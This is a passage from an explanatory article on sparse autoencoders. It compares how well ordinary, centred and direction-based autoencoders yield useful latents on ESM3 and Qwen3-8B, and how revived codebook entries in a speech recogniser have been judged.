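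The evidence for centring is stronger. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one ESM3 latent captured well. Ordinary autoencoders with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents captured 61, 69 and 73 concepts, and centred ones of the same sizes captured 100, 121 and 127. If about 75% of the largest ordinary autoencoder's latents were dead, as in the training run described above, it had about as many live latents as the smallest centred one but captured 27 fewer concepts. Its live latents were therefore probably worse too, which makes sense if many of them activate on almost every input.

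Naihin and Stambler show most directly that latents can be alive without being useful. With AuxK, ordinary and direction-based autoencoders with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B both kept at least 99% of their latents alive and rebuilt the vectors equally well. But when the single best latent was used to recognise a labelled property, such as the language of a text, average accuracy across eight datasets was 66.7% for the ordinary autoencoder and 81.3% for the direction-based one.

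To find out why, they paired latents across the two autoencoders that activated on the same tokens and pointed in the same direction. Of the ordinary autoencoder's 64,450 live latents, 55,789 had no partner, and 86% of these latents' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. They seem to detect length, which the model mostly discards before its next computation. However, when one language model described the latents and another tested the descriptions, about a fifth of the latents in each autoencoder were judged interpretable. The unpaired latents may therefore carry information that the eight datasets don't test. The ordinary autoencoder also did better at recognising sentiment.

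Researchers have mostly judged revived codes by reconstruction. In Łańcucki and colleagues' speech recogniser, re-estimating the codebook gave a much higher perplexity than the EMA update but almost the same error rate. This resembles AuxK's small gain from thousands of extra latents, but it doesn't show whether a person could interpret the extra codes. The test of the single best latent needs only labelled examples and a record of which units were active, so researchers could run it on a language model's codebook with and without restarts.
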